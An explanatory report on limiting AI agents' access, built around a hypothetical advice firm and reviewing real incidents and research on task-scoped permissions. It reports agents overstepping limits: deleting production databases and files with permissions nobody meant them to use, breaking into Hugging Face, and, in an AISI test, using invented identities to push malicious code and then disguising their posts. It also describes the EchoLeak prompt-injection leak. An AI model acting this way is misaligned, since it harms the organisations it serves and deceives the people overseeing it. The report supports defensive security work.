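The rights to edit contracts and approve payments are especially dangerous together. If the agent could only read contracts, a false payment would conflict with the contract on file, and an auditor could find the mismatch. If it could edit contracts but not approve payments, somebody else would still have to approve the payment. With both rights, the attacker can approve a false payment and change the contract to match it. The attacker could also use the agent's email access, which none of the listed steps needs, to write to suppliers in the organisation's name.

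A review of the minor tool alone might well have passed it, because the tool became dangerous only through its connection to the agent.

### Harmless permissions that add up

Splitting the two rights between separate agents might not solve the problem. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from Android phones, where one app can read email credentials and another has internet access. The two apps can steal the credentials together, although neither could do so alone.

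Suppose the advice firm has one agent that writes notes in client files and another that approves withdrawals if the notes support them. The first agent can't move money and the second can't write notes, so both look reasonable on a list of permissions. But anyone who controls the first agent can get a withdrawal approved by writing notes that support it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) calls this decision manipulation. Parisel also looks for agents that can both approve another agent's access and influence what it does, and for chains of influence that connect areas a firm wants to keep apart, such as financial controls and production systems.

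In Parisel's model, one agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The link counts only if their permissions reach far enough apart in the organisation. To measure this, he draws the organisation as a tree, with the whole company at level 0, divisions at level 1, departments at level 2 and teams at level 3. The distance between two resources is

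d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. In his worked example, Finance and Engineering belong to the same division, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, a Finance resource and an Engineering resource are about 0.219 apart. Two resources in different Finance teams, with the same F, are only 0.055 apart. Parisel sets the threshold for counting a link at the first of these values.

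That choice exposes a weakness, because two resources within Finance are never more than 0.0625 apart, even with F at its maximum of 2. If the note-writer and the approver both worked only in Finance, the check would not flag them, although they are a textbook case of the problem. A firm could lower the threshold, but it would then have to review more links, many of them harmless. Parisel gives an illustration but no measurements, so it is unclear how many false alarms a useful threshold would produce. His more basic point, that a firm has to review its agents' permissions together, doesn't depend on the formula.

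### Do agents only inherit old problems?

Most of these routes to harm also exist with human employees, who make mistakes, fall for fraudulent emails and lose passwords. TechRadar's *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion piece by the chief marketing officer of the security company Mimecast, argues that agents simply expose access problems that firms never fixed. An agent typically runs with an employee's access rights, so the article describes it as a familiar insider risk that now moves faster. The Australian Signals Directorate partly agrees and wants organisations to manage agents within existing security frameworks.

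The argument works well for stolen credentials, since a credential opens the same records whether a firm issued it to a person, an agent or an ordinary program. It is weaker where the harm depends on what the holder of a permission chooses to do. Dana, the senior adviser, may have had the right to export the whole client list for ten years without using it, because she knows the export would look strange and she could lose her job. Many over-broad accounts cause no harm because people leave most of their permissions unused. Yang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that agents will also leave them unused, especially when the ordinary route fails. However, they tested no people, so their results don't show how large the difference is.

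An agent's speed and ability to work around the clock also increase the possible harm. Suppose a misread instruction leads to a wrong change in each of 20,000 client records. At six minutes a record, an employee would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and somebody would probably complain in the first week. An agent that makes one change every two seconds would finish in about 11 hours, so it could start on Friday evening and be done before anyone woke up on Saturday. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they carried out roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, according to a Hugging Face count reported by TechRadar.

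A good record is also a less reliable guide to how an agent will behave than to how an employee will. An employee will probably handle an address change tomorrow much as she did today, but an agent may not. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a minor error into a major one. A month without trouble may mean only that the agent hasn't yet encountered a failed tool or an odd email that would make it act differently.

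The TechRadar article concedes much of this, accepting that software for preventing data leaks assumes a person moving files at human speed, and that agents cut the time between a careless setting and the resulting harm to seconds. Its claim of "no new risk" is therefore about where the problems come from, and leaves open how much damage they can now do. The advice firm can reuse its access reviews and its routine for closing the accounts of people who leave. But its experience of how rarely wide permissions cause trouble is a poor guide to the risk from agents, because that experience is with human users.

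## What has gone wrong with agents that could reach client records and critical systems?

There have now been enough accidents with AI agents for real cases to replace some of the hypothetical ones. In the best-documented accidents, an agent deleted a live system using permissions that nobody had meant it to use that way. In August 2025, thieves took client records from hundreds of companies by using an AI product's stolen credentials directly. Much of the detail comes from the companies involved, which had reasons to blame somebody else.

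### PocketOS and the token in a file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the product where developers try out changes. It found a credential for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, in a file on the computer and used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

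Jer Crane, the founder, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). He wrote that the backups were lost too, and he put more blame on failures at two vendors than on a single bad command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data. Some outlets misdate the deletion, possibly because Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon".

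The table compares Crane's account with Railway's, which comes from Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane's complaint about the token comes from gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a commentary that quotes him.

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | PocketOS made it to manage web addresses, and nothing warned him that it could do more | It opened the whole account, the widest access on offer. Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
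| How did the deletion work? | One call deleted live data | The API deleted at once on any valid request, while the dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action |
| What happened to the backups? | The same call deleted them | The call made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site |
| Is the data lost? | Yes, when he wrote his post | No, Railway recovered all of it |

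The accounts conflict only on the last two rows, and the later evidence favours Railway. Railway's first messages to PocketOS suggested that the data couldn't be recovered, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message from Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered it. The damage was therefore a long outage and a weekend without current records, which is serious for a business that can't hand over a car without them, but the data was not permanently lost.

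Railway concedes most of Crane's point about the token. Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is doubtful, because the three kinds of token he lists differ in how much of an account they cover (everything, one workspace or one project), not in which actions they allow. A token for the production project alone could presumably still have deleted that project's database. Only Railway's OAuth option has permissions for particular actions, and Railway designed it for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

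Checking the agent's own list of permissions would not have revealed the danger. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes the agent as allowed to work with production-level access, but Railway found that the agent came across the token on the computer, which suggests that nobody had granted that access for the task. In practice, an agent that can read files has every permission granted by the credentials stored in them. If an administrator at the advice firm once saved a database key on the agent's computer, an agent with permission to read one client's record can read all 20,000.

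Much of the press coverage concerned the "confession" in Crane's title. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about why it acted, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request whether or not it matches what led to the command. It is better evidence that the agent had been given written rules against such actions and that they didn't stop it. In RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, Git in Sky founder Sergei Zhitinsky says a ban that exists only in the conversation with a model technically restricts nothing.

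Railway changed its API after the accident so that users can undo any deletion for 48 hours, and it now also delays deleting backups. It promised to make clearer what each token can access. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects to open. He goes too far in saying that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, since an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to call. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

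### Amazon's Kiro: access control or autonomy?

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

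Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the Financial Times story appeared in February 2026, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon had already told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which it called a problem of user access control, not AI autonomy.

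Both sides agree that the damage was limited. A senior AWS employee who criticised the practice to the newspaper also called the outages small. The 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources, since Amazon gave no duration in its rebuttal.

They disagree more sharply about a second incident, which employees said involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. However, The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true if something went wrong inside the company without reaching customers, so Amazon seems to have denied the damage more clearly than it denied that an incident occurred.

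"User access control" and "AI autonomy" are both needed to explain the December outage. The engineer's permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro did so because it chose a drastic repair. If the engineer's role had been narrower, AWS would have blocked the command. If Kiro had chosen a more modest repair, the excess permissions would have gone unused, as Dana's right to export the advice firm's client list did for ten years.

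Amazon's best argument is that any tool or person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. That is true, but the risk from autonomy depends on how often an agent chooses deletion where an engineer would have looked for a smaller fix. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures that others could check.

Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and trained its staff. According to The Decoder, these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. This seems a little unfair, because companies also add reviews after purely human mistakes, and a second reviewer could have caught either the excessive role or the plan to delete. Amazon's point that Kiro asks for authorisation by default is more awkward for the company, because it means that someone had either changed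 that setting or approved the deletion. Amazon's statements don't make clear which happened.

How a company describes the cause of a failure still matters, because it affects what the company fixes. If AWS had treated the outage only as an access problem, it could have corrected one engineer's role and left the agent able to delete everything that role still covered.

### Deletions in the autumn of 2026

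The same argument about blame came up again in October 2026, when the Swedish edition of the television contest *The Challenge* lost its finished season. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the edited programmes. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown". The premiere was moved from 22 November to 2027, and Aftonbladet put the lost work at several hundred days.

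TV4 later investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. As with Kiro, a human mistake doesn't rule out an agent's involvement, since giving an agent the wrong access is also a human mistake. But TV4 has kept the details private, and nobody has published a log or named the agent, so its involvement is an allegation for now. Neither side disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, and the producers have to edit the season again.

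There is better evidence for a smaller accident because the victim described it himself. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he returned to a message saying Claude had accidentally deleted his final syllabus and a year of class notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox. The task required permission to edit one set of notes, but the agent could also delete unrelated documents.

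Baude and PocketOS got their files back, but the television producers did not. In all three cases, the harm depended less on why the deletion happened than on whether a usable copy survived elsewhere.

### Stolen tokens and the records of hundreds of companies

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites for visitors. Its owner, the sales-software company Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many businesses keep their client records. Each connection relied on an OAuth token that Salesloft held. The security company SpecterOps points out in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that customers had in effect extended their own security boundary into Salesloft's cloud. Most of them probably thought of Drift as another approved app.

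Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to reconstruct the theft and published the findings in its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections. Salesforce accepted these tokens as if Drift were using them.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The thief searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other cloud services, so the researchers concluded that the main aim was to get more credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the number with confirmed losses could be lower.

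One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline of the thief's actions, precise to the second. The thief logged in to its Salesforce records on 12 August and spent several days learning how they were organised and how many requests the system allowed. On 17 August the thief copied the text of the company's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and 24 seconds later deleted the record of the copying job. Cloudflare found out six days later from Salesforce and Salesloft.

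The stolen text included names, email addresses and whatever customers had pasted into their messages. Cloudflare searched it and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The thief did not get attachments or access to Cloudflare's own services.

Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. A chat window might need to look up a customer or open a support case, but there is no obvious reason for it to export every case in the system. After the breach, Cloudflare advised giving outside apps the least access they need, never connecting them through administrator accounts, and accepting their credentials only from known internet addresses. The address restriction might have stopped this thief, because Salesloft had a list of the addresses that real Drift traffic used and told customers to treat any others as suspect. It would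 not have stopped someone who could send requests from inside Drift's own environment.

Cloudflare also began replacing the credentials for these connections every week. This limits how long a stolen token works, but the thief took less than five days from his first successful login to the final theft, so all of it could have happened between two weekly replacements.

The intruder also used Drift tokens to read email, but did much less harm there because the tokens gave him narrower access. On 9 August he opened a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations. Larsen and colleagues explain that he could reach only accounts whose users had connected them to Drift, not others at the same company.

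Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft took all of Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September with shorter sessions on internal systems, better logs and fewer privileges. Salesloft also stopped using personal access tokens, a kind of long-lived password, for its GitHub account.

The language model is not at fault in any version of this account, so the theft fits the view that agents inherit old access problems. But the appeal of an AI chat agent may be one reason hundreds of companies had given the same vendor access to their client records.

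### One employee's "Allow All"

The breach of Vercel, which hosts other companies' websites and applications, began with a Context.ai product that Vercel had never bought. The product was a workspace where AI agents made documents and could act in the user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026 an intruder got into Context.ai's AWS environment, probably took users' OAuth tokens, and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

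According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. There he read customers' environment variables. These are settings that an application needs to run, and they often include passwords and keys for other services.

Vercel says he decrypted only "non-sensitive" variables, but the term is misleading because it covers every variable that a customer had not marked as sensitive. That could include a database password if the customer had never noticed the setting. Vercel told customers to treat any keys among these variables as exposed.

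Vercel says the incident originated at Context.ai. Context.ai says that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's own configuration appears to have let an employee grant such broad rights. Both explanations can be true, as with the two accounts of Kiro. The token came from the theft at Context.ai, and Vercel's settings determined how much access it gave.

The size of the loss is less certain than the route of the attack. Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers and later added a few more accounts. It also found some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the incident. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a seller claimed to have Vercel's data and asked $2 million for it, but the security company Trend Micro marks the sale as unverified in its timeline. Trend Micro also lists a customer's claim that OpenAI warned him of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before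 Vercel's bulletin, and notes that this rests on one source.

Context.ai's response shows that a company can investigate an intrusion and still miss stolen tokens. It noticed the intrusion in March, hired investigators, warned one customer and shut the environment down. It did not learn until April, when Vercel supplied more information, that the tokens had probably been stolen too. By then it had closed the consumer product, and it has since tightened security in its remaining systems. Vercel introduced safer defaults for environment variables and a clearer activity log, and closed the incident on 16 October.

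Vercel's managers could have reviewed every agent they had bought without finding this one. At the advice firm, an adviser could likewise give an unknown company access to her clients' emails in a few seconds by connecting her work account to a free note-taking agent.

### A leak that researchers demonstrated

Researchers have also found flaws that could leak data before anyone was known to have exploited them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is on Willison's list of assistants with this weakness, answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files she is allowed to read. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a Copilot flaw called EchoLeak. An attacker could email the employee a prompt injection. If she later asked Copilot a related question, it could pick up that email and put confidential text in the web address of an image. Her browser would then send the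 text to the attacker when it requested the image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. The attack didn't require the employee to click on anything, but it was a demonstration, unlike the Drift theft, in which companies lost data.

### Agents that went beyond the access they were given

In every confirmed theft and deletion above, a system accepted a valid credential. Other agents in 2026 worked around limits or took actions that no one had anticipated when setting permissions. Most of these cases occurred while AI developers or governments were testing or training models.

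In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer.

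The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, found similar behaviour in its own systems. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. After someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used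 them.

AISI had given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules. But AISI says the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

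A security alert on 28 July led to the discovery of the behaviour three days after it began, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. AISI is now restricting internet access in these exercises, adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checking that the tasks are solvable. Narrower access would probably have prevented most of the attempted harm, since an agent that can only download approved tools can't open accounts or write to strangers.

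Narrower permissions would have helped less in the Hugging Face case, because the company had never given OpenAI's agents permission to enter. The relevant protections there are strong isolation around the agents, strong defences on the system they attack, and someone watching the agents while they work.

The behaviour has also occurred in ordinary use, on a much smaller scale. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI personal assistant that booked gym classes. The agent changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not undo. The agent needed some access to the gym's system to book classes, so much of the remedy lay with the gym, whose software should not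 have let one customer's assistant remove another customer.

### Why incidents cannot give a failure rate

A manager at the advice firm would like to know how often an agent with a given permission does serious damage, but the largest available collection of cases, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by the security company Cyera, doesn't show this. It counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. According to RIAMO's summary, the researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, found 344 that concerned companies, and confirmed real damage in 137, including 65 deletions. The difference between 188 and 137 presumably comes from cases where the harm was minor or hard to confirm.

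These reports can't give a failure rate, because they don't show how many tasks agents carried out. If companies' agents carried out 10 million tasks in that period, 65 deletions would mean one in about 154,000, but if they carried out 10 billion, it would be one in about 154 million. The reports also miss an unknown number of deletions, because a company that recovers its files within an hour has little reason to tell anyone. Public lists are more likely to include accidents that are dramatic, that customers notice, or that a founder describes on X.

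The entries themselves can be out of date or disputed. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records significant data loss. The entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane learned that Railway had recovered all the data. Anyone counting incidents also has to decide whether the Kiro outage was an AI failure, whether an agent deleted the Swedish programmes, and whether to include Drift, where the model was not at fault.

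RIAMO reports that the agent almost always had access to a command line or a code store and did not ask for confirmation before dangerous commands. Those conditions fit the way the accidents happened, but many coding agents that never caused trouble may have worked under them too. Without knowing how many, nobody can calculate how much the conditions raise the risk. Cyera also estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, and its estimate assumes that the person asked would have noticed the problem and refused.

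The figures from AISI's test imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But these were hacking exercises with the safety filters off, and the runs were not independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so the 21% rate is almost no help in estimating the risk from an agent that updates addresses.

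The advice firm's own records would be more relevant, but a short trial can't rule out a rare disaster. Suppose its agent causes an average of one disaster per 100,000 requests. At 500 requests a day, that is one every 200 working days. A trial of 21 working days would cover 10,500 requests and have about a 90% chance of ending without a disaster. The firm might then widen the agent's access because of that result.

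## How can an agent's access be limited to its task?

The advice firm can't learn from a 21-day trial how often its agent will cause a disaster, but it can limit how much of the firm each disaster could affect by restricting the agent's access. Most organisations have a lot of unneeded access they could remove. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2023 Microsoft report in which user and program accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites Koishybayev and colleagues, who found in 2022 that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code, for example) had more permissions than they needed.

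Neither figure is about AI agents. In the 1% figure, a right to read a public file also counts the same as a right to delete a database, and some unused permissions are there for emergencies. But an agent that uses an existing account probably starts with far more access than its task requires. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a common type of GitHub token gives a coding assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

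### From a new request to an expired credential

Least privilege for an agent means issuing permissions for each task and taking them back afterwards. At the advice firm, an address change would go through four steps:

1. The firm registers the agent under its own identity, which opens no client records by itself.
2. When a client's email creates a request, a credential service issues a token that names the agent, the client, the permitted actions and an expiry time ten minutes away.
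3. Each time the model asks for a tool, software between the agent and the database compares the call with the token and either forwards or refuses it.
4. When the agent finishes the request, or the ten minutes run out, the service cancels the token. The next request starts with no access.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to an agent's lasting identity.

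Short-lived tokens that each open one client's record greatly reduce how much data is exposed. If each of the 500 daily requests keeps a token valid for three minutes, about three client records are accessible at any moment of an eight-hour day, and none at night. A standing key would leave all 20,000 accessible around the clock. A thief who copies one token gets access to one client's record for a few minutes.

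An AI model doesn't need access to the token that authorizes its actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and carries out the permitted operations. A prompt injection can't make an agent reveal a password it doesn't have. However, the intermediary and the credential service then become the firm's most attractive targets, as Salesloft's store of Drift tokens was.

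Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can already give an app a token that expires after an hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes fine-grained permission control as still uncommon in agent products.

Cancelling an agent's token stops its next call, but Zhou and Zhang point out that it doesn't cancel a request another service has already accepted or recall information that has reached someone else. If a call times out, the firm may not know whether the action happened. Repeating an address change does no harm, but an agent that retries a payment may pay twice.

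### One address change at five levels

A firm can narrow an agent's access at five levels, from the tools shown to the model to what a sub-agent receives. The table applies them to the client who has moved house.

| Level | Broad access | Access for this address change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the model can see | Every tool the firm has connected | Find a record, change a contact field, reply to the client |
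| Calls the software allows | Any visible tool at any time | One change, after the agent has opened the record and while the request is open |
| Arguments in a call | Any client and any field | The client number on the request, and the postal address field |
| Data that comes back | The whole file | Her name, her current address and the details needed to check who she is |
| What a sub-agent receives | The agent's own token | The new address, and a right to look it up in a postal database |

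Hiding a tool from a model, such as a payment tool, is easy and removes one way the model can go wrong, but it is weak protection on its own. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found in a file, and hiding tools would not have changed what that token could do.

The limit on arguments keeps the agent from entering the new address in the wrong file, even if it confuses two clients with the same surname. The software takes the client number from the request and refuses a call with any other number.

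Limits like this can disappear as a request passes between systems. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the software records that rule correctly. But the credential it issues for the mail service lets the agent send mail without restricting the recipient, so the service would also accept a message to Bob. The restriction is lost even though every component works as designed. The advice firm would have the same problem if its policy limited replies to the client but its mail credential allowed any recipient. The firm has to write the recipient into the credential or check each message before it reaches the mail service.

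Returning less data to the agent limits the harm a hidden instruction could do, because whatever the agent reads stays in its input for the rest of the task. For example, an agent that never receives a client's account balance can't email it to anyone.

Sub-agents need a joint limit as well as individual ones. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two purchasing agents. If each of them may buy one item, the user can end up with two even though both agents respected their limits. To prevent this, the software can keep a shared record in which each agent reserves a purchase before making it. The software must check what is left and reserve it in a single step, or both agents could claim the last item.

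### Why job roles fit agents badly

Most organisations grant access by job role. A service-desk role at the advice firm would cover reading any client's record, editing contact details and sending email, because everyone on the desk will eventually do all three. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes roles as a compromise. Changing an employee's permissions for every task would take too much staff time, so firms set them once for the whole job.

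The compromise is riskier for an agent, because the agent holds the full role during every request and may be more likely than Dana to use permissions the task doesn't need. It is also less necessary, because an agent's task usually arrives as text before the work begins, and software can read the text and work out the permissions in about a second. An employee's next task, by contrast, may come from a phone call or a conversation in the corridor.

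### Working out permissions from the text of a task

Noyan tested this idea on 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the minimum permissions it needed out of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email. Each permission added one, two or three points of exposure depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points.

Two limits then reduced that exposure. One was a fixed list of permissions for each department, similar to a job role. The other was a classifier, a small language model called RoBERTa-large, that read the task and predicted which permissions it needed. The riskier a permission, the more confident the classifier had to be before the system granted it. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested the system on the other 100.

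| Permissions at the start of a task | Average exposure (out of 31) | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Department list | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Department list and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The drop from 22.35 to 4.85 measures what roles leave exposed. The 84.4% figure slightly overstates the system's success because it counts every permission the system removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The more impressive result is that only 0.53 of the remaining 4.85 points came from permissions the task didn't need.

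The 23% is the main failure. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types. No setting met both conditions with either RoBERTa-large or Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model. At its standard setting, Haiku left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission, but its precision was 0.842. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models made both kinds of error on the AuthBench benchmark, withholding access that tasks needed and granting access they didn't.

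Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to the list of permissions rather than the classifier. The permission to read a database, which covered both harmless and sensitive data, accounted for 34% of the excess risk. No classifier can separate two kinds of access that share one label. The advice firm would have the same problem if a single permission covered reading a client's whole record. If it had separate permissions for contact details and finances, an agent changing an address could be given access to the contact details only.

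There are also reasons to expect worse results in practice. The tasks were synthetic, and the classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments, so it may have learned patterns specific to them. None of the tasks was malicious, and Noyan accepts that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker influenced the task description.

This last weakness is serious for the advice firm because its tasks come from clients' emails. A message such as "I've moved, and please send my whole file to my accountant" explicitly requests wide permissions. The firm could limit this risk with a short menu of request types, each with a fixed set of permissions. A malicious email could then, at this stage, lead only to the wrong choice from the menu.

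### Rules that users write themselves

The person who uses the agent, rather than a classifier, could decide what it may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

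Some participants decided on every action. Others had a model that allowed some actions and passed the rest to them. A third group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people with standing rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on everything and 54% for those with the model. Only the gap between 40% and 60% was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants spent time writing the rules, and the total time was not reliably lower.

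Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private data would have stopped every unrequested action in that category without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

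Yan can't say why people with standing rules approved more than the others. The categories were very broad, and no real money or data was at stake. Some participants joined the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

The advice firm has an easier job than these participants because it knows what an address change involves before it writes the rule. Banning payments during address changes restricts much less than banning all spending, and the firm loses nothing by it.

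### Checking the rules at each call

Some actions are dangerous only in combination, and checking permissions before the work starts handles these badly. Noyan also tested rules that banned certain pairs, such as reading an uploaded file and making a web request. The rules had no effect when used with the classifier, because it never granted a banned pair. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to the department lists, they blocked 31% of legitimate tasks in the data department. Those tasks all needed web requests but not uploaded files. The department's list contained both, so the rule removed web requests for everyone.

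Across the company, the rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which would never have used both halves of the banned pair. A system that blocked an agent only when it tried to use the second half should let those 56 through, though Noyan did not test such a system.

*Progent* (2025) presents a system that checks an agent's tool calls as they happen. Its rules allow or forbid each tool and can set conditions on the arguments. A language model can write the rules from the user's request and update them as results come in. At the advice firm, the rule for an address change could allow the edit tool to change only that client's address, and the system would block any other edit before it reached the database.

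*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies several limits to this approach: hand-written rules can contain errors, the system checks tool calls but not the agent's written answers, and a hostile tool result could lead the model to loosen the rules. Zhou and Zhang describe Progent as requiring approval before it expands a policy, which should remove much of that last risk if the person approving the change recognises the problem.

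Progent mainly checks one call at a time. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes SEAgent, which tracks how information moves between calls. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database with security-relevant attributes, and rules block or flag certain paths between them. For example, the advice firm could stop an agent from sending a message outside the firm after it has read an outsider's email and then a client's finances.

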